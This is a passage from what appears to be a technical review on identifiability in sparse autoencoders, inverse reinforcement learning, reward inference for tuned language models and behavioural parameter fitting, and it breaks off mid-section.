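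*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) does include a condition on variety. For every feature, there must be some chance that two randomly chosen inputs share that feature and no other. This excludes both examples, because any two inputs with "short" also share "begins with S".

They also replace spark with a condition that measures how close the columns are to being dependent. Two nearly identical directions are independent, strictly speaking, but raising one and lowering the other barely changes the activation, so this is a sloppy direction in the code. Their condition is

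$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every $z$ whose active features all come from the codes of two actual inputs. When $\delta$ is small, no such change to the code can go almost unnoticed in the activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two autoencoders meet this condition, the features and their strengths vary enough, and the reconstruction error is at most $\varepsilon$ on almost every input, then the two dictionaries match up to order and sign, with a discrepancy that shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The codes match in the same sense. Real autoencoders are far from that limit. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the squared error in this paper is between 15% and 18% of the activation's squared length.

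### Planted features

Researchers can measure recovery directly on artificial activations built from directions they have chosen. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders had the right number of features and the right sparsity. Two common kinds explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions matched a learned feature with a similarity of at least 0.8. When some directions occurred much more often than others, both kinds explained 71% of the variance and recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

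These failures are weak evidence about whether the data determine the directions, since a third of the variance was still unexplained. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in the version with equal frequencies, so the directions were recoverable and the other methods missed them. The experiment does show that a method can achieve a respectable reconstruction score while recovering almost none of the directions.

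Known features can also come from the network itself. A network trained on transcripts of chess games has to represent the board, and the true position is always available. In a study by Karvonen and colleagues, also reviewed by Shi and colleagues, simple linear classifiers recovered the board properties with a score of 0.98, while single features from the best dictionaries matched them with a score of 0.48. Dictionaries from a network with random weights scored 0.11, so the autoencoders had found some of the board but missed much of what the classifiers could recover. Dictionaries of size 4,096 and 8,192 were indistinguishable on the usual scores, which don't require known features, but the larger one matched the board better.

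### Training the same autoencoder twice

Nobody has the true list of features for a language model, so researchers check whether a second training run finds the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same part of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of the two runs and counted a pair as shared if the directions for detecting the feature (in $W$) and for writing it back (in $D$) each had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

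The similarity threshold of 0.7 is lenient in that it allows two directions to be 45 degrees apart. But two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance.

Longer training increased the overlap in features between runs, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK ones. These effects help explain why other studies report much higher overlap, such as the 94% that Leask and colleagues found for dictionaries of 3,072 features. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features had appeared in no other run.

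Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar one. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Most appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none.

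Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Deleting stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Stable features were active about two and a half times as often, but the fourfold difference in number more than offset this. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

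Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features span a similar space from run to run, and they don't regard these features as noise. Suppose some activations vary within three dimensions without favoring any particular axes. One run might use (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses three directions that include (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). That direction has a similarity of 0.58 to each of the first run's directions, so it counts as new, although both sets of directions span the same space. The researchers reproduced the effect with planted features. However, by their measure the space of unstable features has an effective dimension of between 450 and 500 out of 768, so knowing that a feature lies in it narrows down its direction much less than in the three-dimensional example.

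Different runs can agree without recovering the true features, because they can all make the same mistake. With the French contracts, for example, every run would arrive at (0.71, 0.71). In an artificial test by Wang and colleagues, ordinary autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.57 to one another but only 0.48 to the planted dictionary they were meant to recover.

Runs can also agree because they share the same initialization. Shi and colleagues discuss a method whose reported stability came from giving every run the same starting directions, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. The method lost its advantage when the starting directions were chosen independently for each run.

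### Two attempts to make the features repeatable

Wang and colleagues try to get repeatable features by imposing an order. Their autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from its first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. The artificial test had 100 planted directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time:

| Autoencoder | Similarity between runs | Similarity to planted directions | Reconstruction error |
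|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.026 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.007 |

The ordered version is better on all three scores, which surprised Wang and colleagues because it works under an extra restriction. But in a second artificial test, its reconstruction was worse than that of the alternatives and its consistency was about the same.

Wang and colleagues compared the ordered autoencoder with Matryoshka autoencoders, which order groups of features rather than individual ones, on the language models Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-70M. On Gemma, with 4,096 features, the ordered autoencoder agreed better between runs on the features at the front, but worse on average over the whole dictionary. The later features may hardly have been trained. When two runs had the same starting weights but different text, the order of their features matched almost perfectly, and Wang and colleagues suspect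 this is because the later features had barely changed from their starting weights.

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK autoencoder. They allow negative strengths, because ordinary dictionaries often waste two columns on a direction and its near opposite. They add a penalty for features that are active together and nearly dependent. They also compute the code in five steps instead of one, because a single step often can't find the best code even when the dictionary is right.

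On artificial data with 4,096 planted directions, all three changes together cut the reconstruction error from 0.447 to 0.001 and raised the similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary version, because about half the planted strengths were negative and it can only represent positive ones. Still, their theorem predicts this near-perfect agreement between runs at near-zero error.

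The results on Pythia-160M were different. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above:

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity between runs | Overlap in active features | Removing a misleading cue | Selective removal of a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| Negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| Penalty for near-dependence | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
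| Five-step code | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

Higher is better in every column except the first. The version that reconstructs best, which someone choosing by held-out error alone would pick, has the features least likely to reappear in another run. The most repeatable version is nearly the worst at reconstruction. The same pattern appeared in an image network.

### Switching features off

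The last two columns of the table are intervention tests. In the first, a researcher takes a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, switches off the features that carry the cue, and measures how much better the classifier detects the intended concept. In the second, a researcher switches off the features for one concept and checks whether the classifier for that concept gets worse while classifiers for other concepts don't. These scores don't track either reconstruction or repeatability, but there is reason to doubt them. According to Shi and colleagues, an audit by Chanin tried the first test on artificial activations, and an ideal dictionary, which held 4,096 planted directions with exactly the right strengths, ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones. The second score is noisy; in one setting, rerunning the test on an unchanged dictionary moved the result by about 23%.

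Interventions on known features are more informative. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test by Bal in which 22 planted features each had a close match in the dictionary, with a similarity above 0.9. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matches never activated when their planted feature was present, compared with up to 17 in a deliberately degraded one. A match that doesn't activate can't detect the feature, and switching it off has no effect. An autoencoder can therefore recover a feature's direction in $D$ and still fail to predict the effect of switching the feature off, because its activation depends on $W$.

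A direction can also matter for reconstructing a network's activations without affecting its behaviour. In another study that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary dictionary, trained to preserve the activations, used 593 features for the direction in which they varied most. Changing the activations along that direction affected the network's output only at the first position in the text. A dictionary trained to preserve the output used two features for that direction.

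Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained everything else on a real language model. On a test of how well written descriptions predict a feature's activity, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test that edits facts by changing features, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Such scores are evidently a poor guide to whether training found the right directions.

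The negative results do not hold on every test. In the task of naming the recipient of an object, which earlier studies of circuits also used, a trained autoencoder was markedly better than one with frozen random directions at changing GPT-2's answer with a few edits. Shi and colleagues also stress that the negative results concern the method and its scores. Absorption appears even with two features at right angles, where there is no superposition, so it is not evidence for or against superposition in real networks.

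### Whether features need to be unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best viewed as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity. On this view, two dictionaries can divide the activity differently without conflicting, and the test of each is whether it helps with some task.

Sparse autoencoder features have a mixed record on practical tasks. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark in which researchers tried to make language models write about 500 given concepts. Asking the model scored 0.894 out of 2, while changing autoencoder features scored 0.165. Later work raised the autoencoder score considerably by choosing features more carefully, but it remained below the score for asking. Supervised classifiers are also better on average at detecting concepts that have already been named. The advantage of autoencoders is that researchers can use them to find candidate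 concepts nobody had thought to look for, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether another training run would produce different ones.

Nelson and colleagues reply that repeatability is the minimum requirement for anyone who wants to know how the network really works. If two runs produce different candidate mechanisms, they "cannot both be correct". This is too strong when the runs only use different axes for the same space, because both may then describe it accurately. But their argument does count against the claim that one particular direction is a unit of the network's own computation, as a label such as "the deception feature" suggests.

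A convincing label doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has recovered a feature the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite an older study of BERT in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. The participants saw a pattern in 80% of cases for the network's own neurons and in 82% for random directions.

Instability is an even bigger problem for claims that something is absent. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie. But Paulo and Belrose found some features in only one of two runs. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Since a single run can miss a feature this clear, failing to find a lying feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the network has none.

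## Goals and rewards inferred from behaviour

An observer who cannot list what a network represents can still look for a goal that would explain the system's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical method for doing this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. The inverse problem is to find a reward function that would produce the agent's observed actions, given an assumption about how the agent chooses. Ng and Russell introduced the method to machine learning in 2000, but Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that econometricians were already using very similar mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices.

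Inferring a reward is useful because the reward should carry over to new surroundings. A recording of a robot's movements in one kitchen does little to help us predict its movements in another. If we know that the robot's goal is clean plates, we can work out what it would do in both.

### One equation for four rewards

In the usual set-up, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment. A reward that is $t$ steps away counts for $\beta^t$ of its size, where $\beta$ is a number below 1. An action is worth its own reward plus the discounted value $V$ of wherever it leads:

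$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest $Q$. Researchers often assume a noisier agent, which takes better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

The temperature $\sigma$ controls the amount of noise. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their $Q$ values, divided by $\sigma$. Choices therefore show the difference in value between two actions in the same state, but not the value of either action alone.

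Suppose an agent starts in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to room A and the right door to room B. In either room there is only one thing to do, after which the episode ends. The agent goes left 71% of the time, so with $\sigma = 1$, going left must be worth $\ln(0.71/0.29)$, or about 0.9, more than going right. Write $L$ and $R$ for the rewards for using the two doors, $A$ and $B$ for the rewards in the rooms, and let $\beta$ be 0.9. Then all that the observer has learned is

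$$L - R + 0.9(A - B) = 0.9$$

One solution is that the agent values room A ($A = 1$ and the others are 0). Another is that it values going left ($L = 0.9$ and the others are 0). Now somebody swaps the rooms, so that the left door leads to B. The advantage of going left becomes $L - R - 0.9(A - B)$, and the two solutions disagree:

| Inferred reward | Goes left in the original layout | Goes left after the swap |
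|---|---|---|
| Values room A | 71% | 29% |
| Values going left | 71% | 71% |

The observer needs to know only one combination of the four rewards to predict the agent's behaviour in the original layout, and can learn it from data collected there. Predicting the agent's behaviour in the swapped rooms requires a different combination, which no amount of data from the original layout can reveal. An observer therefore needs to know less about an agent's reward to predict its behaviour in familiar surroundings than in new ones.

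### Potential shaping

The two solutions are related by a general ambiguity called potential shaping. Pick any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

If $h = 1$ in room A and 0 everywhere else, the reward for going left rises by $0.9 \times 1$ and the reward in room A falls from 1 to 0. An agent described as valuing room A is then described as valuing going left.

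The change does not affect behaviour because the added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds $\beta h(s_1) - h(s_0)$. The next adds $\beta h(s_2) - h(s_1)$, discounted by $\beta$, so $h(s_1)$ cancels, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only $-h(s_0)$ remains, and the agent cannot change its starting state. But the formula contains the dynamics $p$, so two rewards that are equivalent in one environment will generally stop being equivalent when the dynamics change, as happened when the rooms were swapped.

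Rawat and Rust give an extreme case. Whatever the true reward is, the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

fits the noisy agent's behaviour perfectly when $\sigma = 1$. In the hallway it pays −0.34 for going left and −1.24 for going right. It's just the agent's habits written as a reward, so a perfect fit in familiar surroundings is no evidence that the observer has found a goal.

Other ambiguities are milder. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, provided the agent can't change the episode's length. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature doesn't change its choices either.

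Economists often get a unique answer by assuming that one action in each state has a known reward, usually zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is far from harmless. In the example, each room has only one action, so the assumption makes $A$ and $B$ both zero. If going right also has zero reward, the unique answer is $L = 0.9$, but the observer has simply assumed that the agent doesn't care about room A. Koopmans and Reiersol had already warned in 1950 against obtaining identifiability this way.

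### A rational agent and its mirror image

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is now a planner, which turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with observed behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

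Any reward at all is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The most troubling case is the mirror image. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that does with a reward what $p$ does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A rational agent that gets +1 in room A goes there, and so does an agent that gets −1 there and always picks its worst option. Swapping the rooms doesn't distinguish them, because both would still go to room A. Observing them in more environments of any kind wouldn't distinguish them either, although it can help resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

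The natural reply is that the anti-rational agent is a needlessly complicated explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, and argue that simplicity fails to settle the matter for two reasons. The mirror image costs only two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally complex. And some absurd pairs are simpler than the sensible one. Applying a planner to its reward takes only a short program, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. These pairs come very close to that limit:

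| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what was observed, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for any other |

A sensible account of a person also has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make, and that information makes the account longer. The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that reasonable languages are not like that.

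They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be inferred from observation. Somebody who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to choose between the mirror images, because both planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour. The choice matters once somebody uses the reward with a different planner, for instance to train a more capable agent for the same goal. If the reward had the wrong sign, the new agent would avoid room A.

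Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about people. Developers of an AI agent usually know how they trained it, and if the training method makes rewarded actions more frequent, that is presumably a good reason to reject the anti-rational reading. But knowing the training method doesn't tell developers which mistakes the finished agent makes.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) replace the assumption about the planner with examples. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using behaviour collected on tasks whose rewards they know. With enough data, the method is as accurate as the behaviour allows, however irrational that behaviour is, but this guarantee holds only if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the examples. For AI systems, a developer could supply the examples by training many agents on known rewards,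 but the guarantee would not cover an agent trained differently from all of them.

The alternative is to guess the planner, and Schwarzer and colleagues review several results on the errors this can cause. In one, Hong and colleagues show that when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward parameters.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use

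Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare sources of data with the uses people have for a reward. For each source, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. They then ask which changes would leave the result of a given use the same. The data are sufficient for a use if every change of the former kind is also one of the latter. Applied to the hallway, the comparison looks like this:

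| Change that the original data can't detect | Predicting in the original layout | Predicting after the swap | Training a new rational agent for the original layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every reward | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Double the rewards and the temperature | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Move the reward from room A to going left | No effect | Wrong prediction | No effect |
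| Reverse both planner and reward | No effect | No effect | Avoids room A |

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test is hard to carry out except in simple cases, and that it only says yes or no. If one compatible reward would lead to a slightly worse result than the others, the use counts as prone to failure, just as it would if the result were disastrous. They propose measuring the damage. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all rewards compatible with the data, and $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ the loss from giving the answer $x$ when the true reward is $r$. The robust answer is the one whose worst case is mildest:

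$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

Suppose the agent in the hallway has some mixture of the two rewards. After the swap, it will go left between 29% and 71% of the time. The robust prediction is 50%, which is off by at most 21 percentage points. Most existing methods instead pick one compatible reward and predict from it, which could put them off by as much as 42 points.

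In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated driver called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. Under her true values, always steering right is better than always steering left by 0.39. The learner gets six pieces of evidence about her preferences, and under the rewards compatible with that evidence, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which has a worst-case error of 0.82, compared with 1.64 for an arbitrary compatible reward. Its actual error was 0.19. Since the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't establish which way of steering Alice prefers, and a single inferred reward would not have shown this uncertainty.

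The guarantee depends on the true reward being in $\mathcal{R}$. If the learner is wrong about how Alice chooses, it may not be.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

The observer in the hallway can do better by watching the agent after the swap as well. If it now goes left 29% of the time, there are two equations:

$$L - R + 0.9(A - B) = 0.9, \qquad L - R - 0.9(A - B) = -0.9$$

Together they give $L = R$ and $A - B = 1$, so the agent cares about the rooms and not the doors. These equations still don't fully identify the four rewards, because both hold if 10 is added to $A$ and $B$. But the observer can now predict the agent for any layout in which each door leads to one of the two rooms, even at random. If the left door sometimes opened onto the street instead, the prediction would depend on how much room A is worth compared with no room, which these experiments don't determine.

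Rawat and Rust cite a general theorem by Cao and colleagues, which shows that watching an agent in two environments is enough to determine its reward, apart from a constant added throughout, as long as the dynamics differ enough between the two. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of result to a finite number of demonstrations. A reward learned from at least two experts in sufficiently different environments is guaranteed to transfer to any dynamics, but with a single expert, transfer is guaranteed only for small changes in the dynamics.

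When environments differ only slightly, their data leave sloppy directions, which are combinations of parameters that the data barely constrain. Suppose that, instead of swapping the rooms, somebody makes each door lead to the wrong room 10% of the time. An agent that values room A would go left 67% of the time, and one that values going left would still do so 71% of the time. The observer would need about 560 choices for that gap to equal two standard errors, compared with 5 after a full swap.

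In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) decide where to watch the expert next by computing a Hessian for each available environment. The Hessian measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in that environment depends on each direction in the space of rewards. Its curvature is zero in directions that correspond to potential shaping or to rewards in unreachable states. Their method first watches the expert in each environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the environment expected to add the most information about directions that are still uncertain.

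The loss in a new environment provably has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from directions that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce it.

In one experiment, they inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in up to ten small random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. They then measured the worst loss of true reward over 1,000 unseen environments. The ten training environments either differed from one another to a similar degree or were a mixture of similar and very different ones:

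| What the method learns | Worst loss (× 100), similar differences | Worst loss (× 100), mixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen for information from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Direct copy of behaviour, one environment only | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows show that, with only one environment to learn from, the inferred reward did worse in new environments than a plain copy of the expert's behaviour, even though transfer is the main reason to infer a reward. Variety in the environments seems to matter more than whether the inferred model is a reward. An imitation method trained across varied environments reached 4.9 in the first column, but only 24.5 in the second.

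From a set of 100 mazes, the method often chose ones in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes were informative because an expert that wanders at random in one shows that all the squares it can reach are equally valuable. With mazes chosen this way, Villin and colleagues needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as they did with 100 when they took the mazes in turn.

The conditions are restrictive. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, the environments must be small enough to list every state, and the main theorems assume a noisily optimal expert whose temperature the observer knows. If the expert departs from that assumption, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how suboptimal the expert is.

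### A worse reward that works as well

A more accurate reward doesn't always give better results after transfer. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. They inferred a reward from a simulated expert under one set of dynamics and used it to choose treatments under another. The standard approach first infers the reward and then plans with it. Hao and colleagues compared this with two methods that solve both problems jointly:

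| Method | Squared error in the reward | Squared error in the value of actions after transfer | True reward lost after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.171 |
| Joint | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.168 |
| Separate stages, then a joint correction | 18.6 | 3.3 | 0.168 |

The method in the last row infers the reward least accurately by far, yet it ties for the smallest loss. Someone choosing by parameter recovery would have rejected it. Hao and colleagues trace its large error to the action of giving no treatment. They measured all other rewards relative to that action, so a mistake about it carries over to every treatment. Such a mistake shifts the rewards of all the treatments in a state together, so it presumably has little effect on the choice among them.

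The example shows that decisions can be equally good even when the reward error is nearly four times as large. It doesn't show that the joint methods make much better decisions, because the losses differ by only about 2%.

### The reward behind a tuned language model

Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, trained on people's judgements, scores the model's responses. If the tuning also penalises the model for moving away from its original version, with strength $\tau$, and reaches its optimum, then the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ follows from the probabilities before and after:

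$$r(x,y) = \tau \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

This is the noisy choice formula again, with a whole response as a single action. If tuning raises the probability of a polite reply from 5% to 20% and lowers the probability of a rude one from 10% to 5%, the reward for the polite reply must be higher by $\tau \ln 8$, or about $2.1\tau$. The constant $c(x)$ can differ between prompts, so rewards for replies to different prompts cannot be compared this way.

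Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to reconstruct such a reward in a case where they knew the true one. They trained a reward model to tell toxic comments from harmless ones and used it to tune two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, to be less toxic. They then inferred a reward by comparing the tuned model's non-toxic outputs with the original model's toxic ones. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the original model's internal activity. They fitted the weights to make non-toxic outputs score higher than toxic ones, with a double penalty for pairs ranked the wrong way round. Adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and doubling all the weights only doubles those differences, so these comparisons determine neither the level nor the scale of the reward.

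In a preliminary experiment with sentences that end in a toxic or harmless adjective, the rank correlation between the inferred and the known reward was only 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Precision was 0.75 and recall 0.90. The larger experiment used real comments:

| Tuned model | Inferred reward's accuracy at detecting toxicity | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 84.2% | 82.4% |
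| Pythia-410M | 88.5% | 86.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the result more cautiously, as up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. Both inferred rewards predicted these preferences slightly better than the known reward did. That makes them good toxicity detectors, but not exact copies of the reward used to train the models. In Jagielski and colleagues' terms for copied networks, these scores measure task accuracy, not fidelity.

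The scores may not show that the method recovered the tuned model's reward. The fitting data already pair non-toxic text with toxic text, so a method could learn to detect toxicity without learning anything about the reward. A useful control would be to tune a model for something unrelated, such as brevity, and check that the method no longer returns a toxicity detector. In the adjective experiment, the inferred reward still had a precision of 0.64 when the researchers left out all the toxic examples, so the contrast between the two kinds of text may not fully explain the scores.

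Joselowitz and colleagues report non-identifiability as one of their main findings, and the accuracy figures are compatible with it. If the two inferred rewards labelled the same comments with 84.2% and 88.5% accuracy, they could disagree on anywhere from about 4% to 27% of them. The researchers also used inferred rewards to tune new language models, which did as well as or better than before on toxicity benchmarks. For tuning, it hardly matters which of several good detectors the method returns.

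The difference between rewards that fit the same behaviour matters more to an auditor who wants to know what the tuned model will do next. One reward might penalise rude words and another might penalise contempt. Both would give most comments similar scores, because contemptuous comments tend to contain rude words, but they would score a politely worded insult differently. To distinguish them, the auditor would have to give the tuned model prompts that invite such insults and see whether it avoids them.

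## Behavioural models fitted to language models

The rewards inferred from the tuned language models were weighted sums of internal activity, and no single weight had a meaning. Psychologists and economists use much smaller models of choice, with a few named parameters, such as learning rate or loss aversion. Researchers now fit these choice models to language models' answers. A finding such as "this model weights losses twice as heavily as equal gains" is easy to understand and use, but it is justified only if the answers determine the value of the underlying parameter.

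### From answers to a number

To measure loss aversion, a researcher can offer a language model a coin flip that either wins $X$ dollars or loses 100 dollars. If the model weights gains by 1 and losses by $\lambda$, the flip is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \times 100$, so the model should accept when $X$ is more than $100\lambda$. If it starts accepting at 225 dollars, its $\lambda$ is 2.25.

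Yee and Koh (2026) also used this as their human benchmark in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, coin flips and seven other kinds of financial decision. At baseline, $\lambda$ was between 1.12 and 1.90, which they describe as part of a bias towards rationality. But their baseline prompt described an analytical investor who goes by expected values, so the low figures may partly reflect the instructions. A prompt describing an investor who finds losses especially painful raised $\lambda$ to 3.00.

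The estimate also depends on the formula. Economists often assume that the value of money grows more slowly than the amount, for instance as $x^{0.88}$. If a model accepts a bet that risks 100 dollars once the possible win reaches 225, a straight-line formula gives $\lambda = 2.25$, while a curved one with that exponent for both gains and losses gives $\lambda = 2.25^{0.88}$, or about 2.04. Varying the stakes can't distinguish the two formulas, because both predict that the model needs to win 2.25 times what it could lose. A choice without losses can. Between a sure sum and an even chance of 100 dollars, the straight-line formula predicts that the model switches to the sure sum at 50 dollars, and the curved one predicts about 45.

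### Sensitivity and value

Most fitted models allow for noise with the rule already used for inferring rewards from a noisy agent, which is called softmax. For two options with values $V_1$ and $V_2$, it reduces to

$$P(\text{choose 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

where the sensitivity $\beta$ is 1 divided by the temperature. A sensitivity of 2 with values of 1 and 0 gives a probability of 0.88. So does a sensitivity of 1 with values of 2 and 0. The choices fix only the product of sensitivity and the difference in value, just as the outputs of $b(ax)$ fix only $ab$. An observer who reports that a language model "cares a lot about option 1" may have found only that it chooses consistently.

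A bonus of known value can distinguish the two choosers. Adding a bonus worth 1 to the other option makes the first chooser indifferent, while the second still picks option 1 in 73% of choices.

In models of learning, a similar trade-off is only partly hidden. Suppose a chooser starts with a value of 0 for both options and, after each reward of 1 from option 1, moves its value a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards 1. Here are two choosers with different learning rates and sensitivities:

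| Rewards so far from option 1 | Chance of choosing it, $\eta = 0.2$, $\beta = 5$ | Chance of choosing it, $\eta = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 10 | 99% | 88% |

The two are identical after one reward and hard to tell apart after two. An experiment with only short games would therefore constrain this combination of parameters poorly, but longer games would determine it.

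### How a recovery study works

A parameter recovery study, like the one in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, checks for such problems before anyone interprets the estimates. The researcher chooses many sets of parameter values, simulates as many answers from each set as the real experiment will collect, and refits the model to the simulated answers. The researcher then compares the recovered values with the true ones, usually by their correlation.

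The correlation between true and recovered parameter values can overstate or understate the accuracy of the estimates. If every recovered value is exactly half the true one, the correlation is still 1. The correlation also depends on how widely the true values vary. If the estimates have random errors of about 0.1, the correlation will be about 0.98 when the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5, but about 0.2 when they have a standard deviation of 0.02, although the estimates are equally accurate in both cases. A recovery study should therefore also report the size of the errors and draw its true values from the range that the real systems cover.

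Researchers also disagree about how high a correlation needs to be. In *BioLLMAgent*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine a learning model, fitted to people playing a card game, with choices suggested by a language model. They call the identifiability of their main parameters excellent, with correlations above 0.67. If those are correlations between true and recovered values, at the lower end the estimates account for only about 45% of the variation in the true values. That may be enough to compare large groups of people, but it isn't enough to describe one person or one AI system.

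### The weight on politeness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In one of their scenarios, somebody has baked a cake, and the language model learns how many stars out of five the speaker would give it. It then chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, which are four descriptions and their negations. The fitted model gives the probability of each phrase $u$ when the true rating is $s$:

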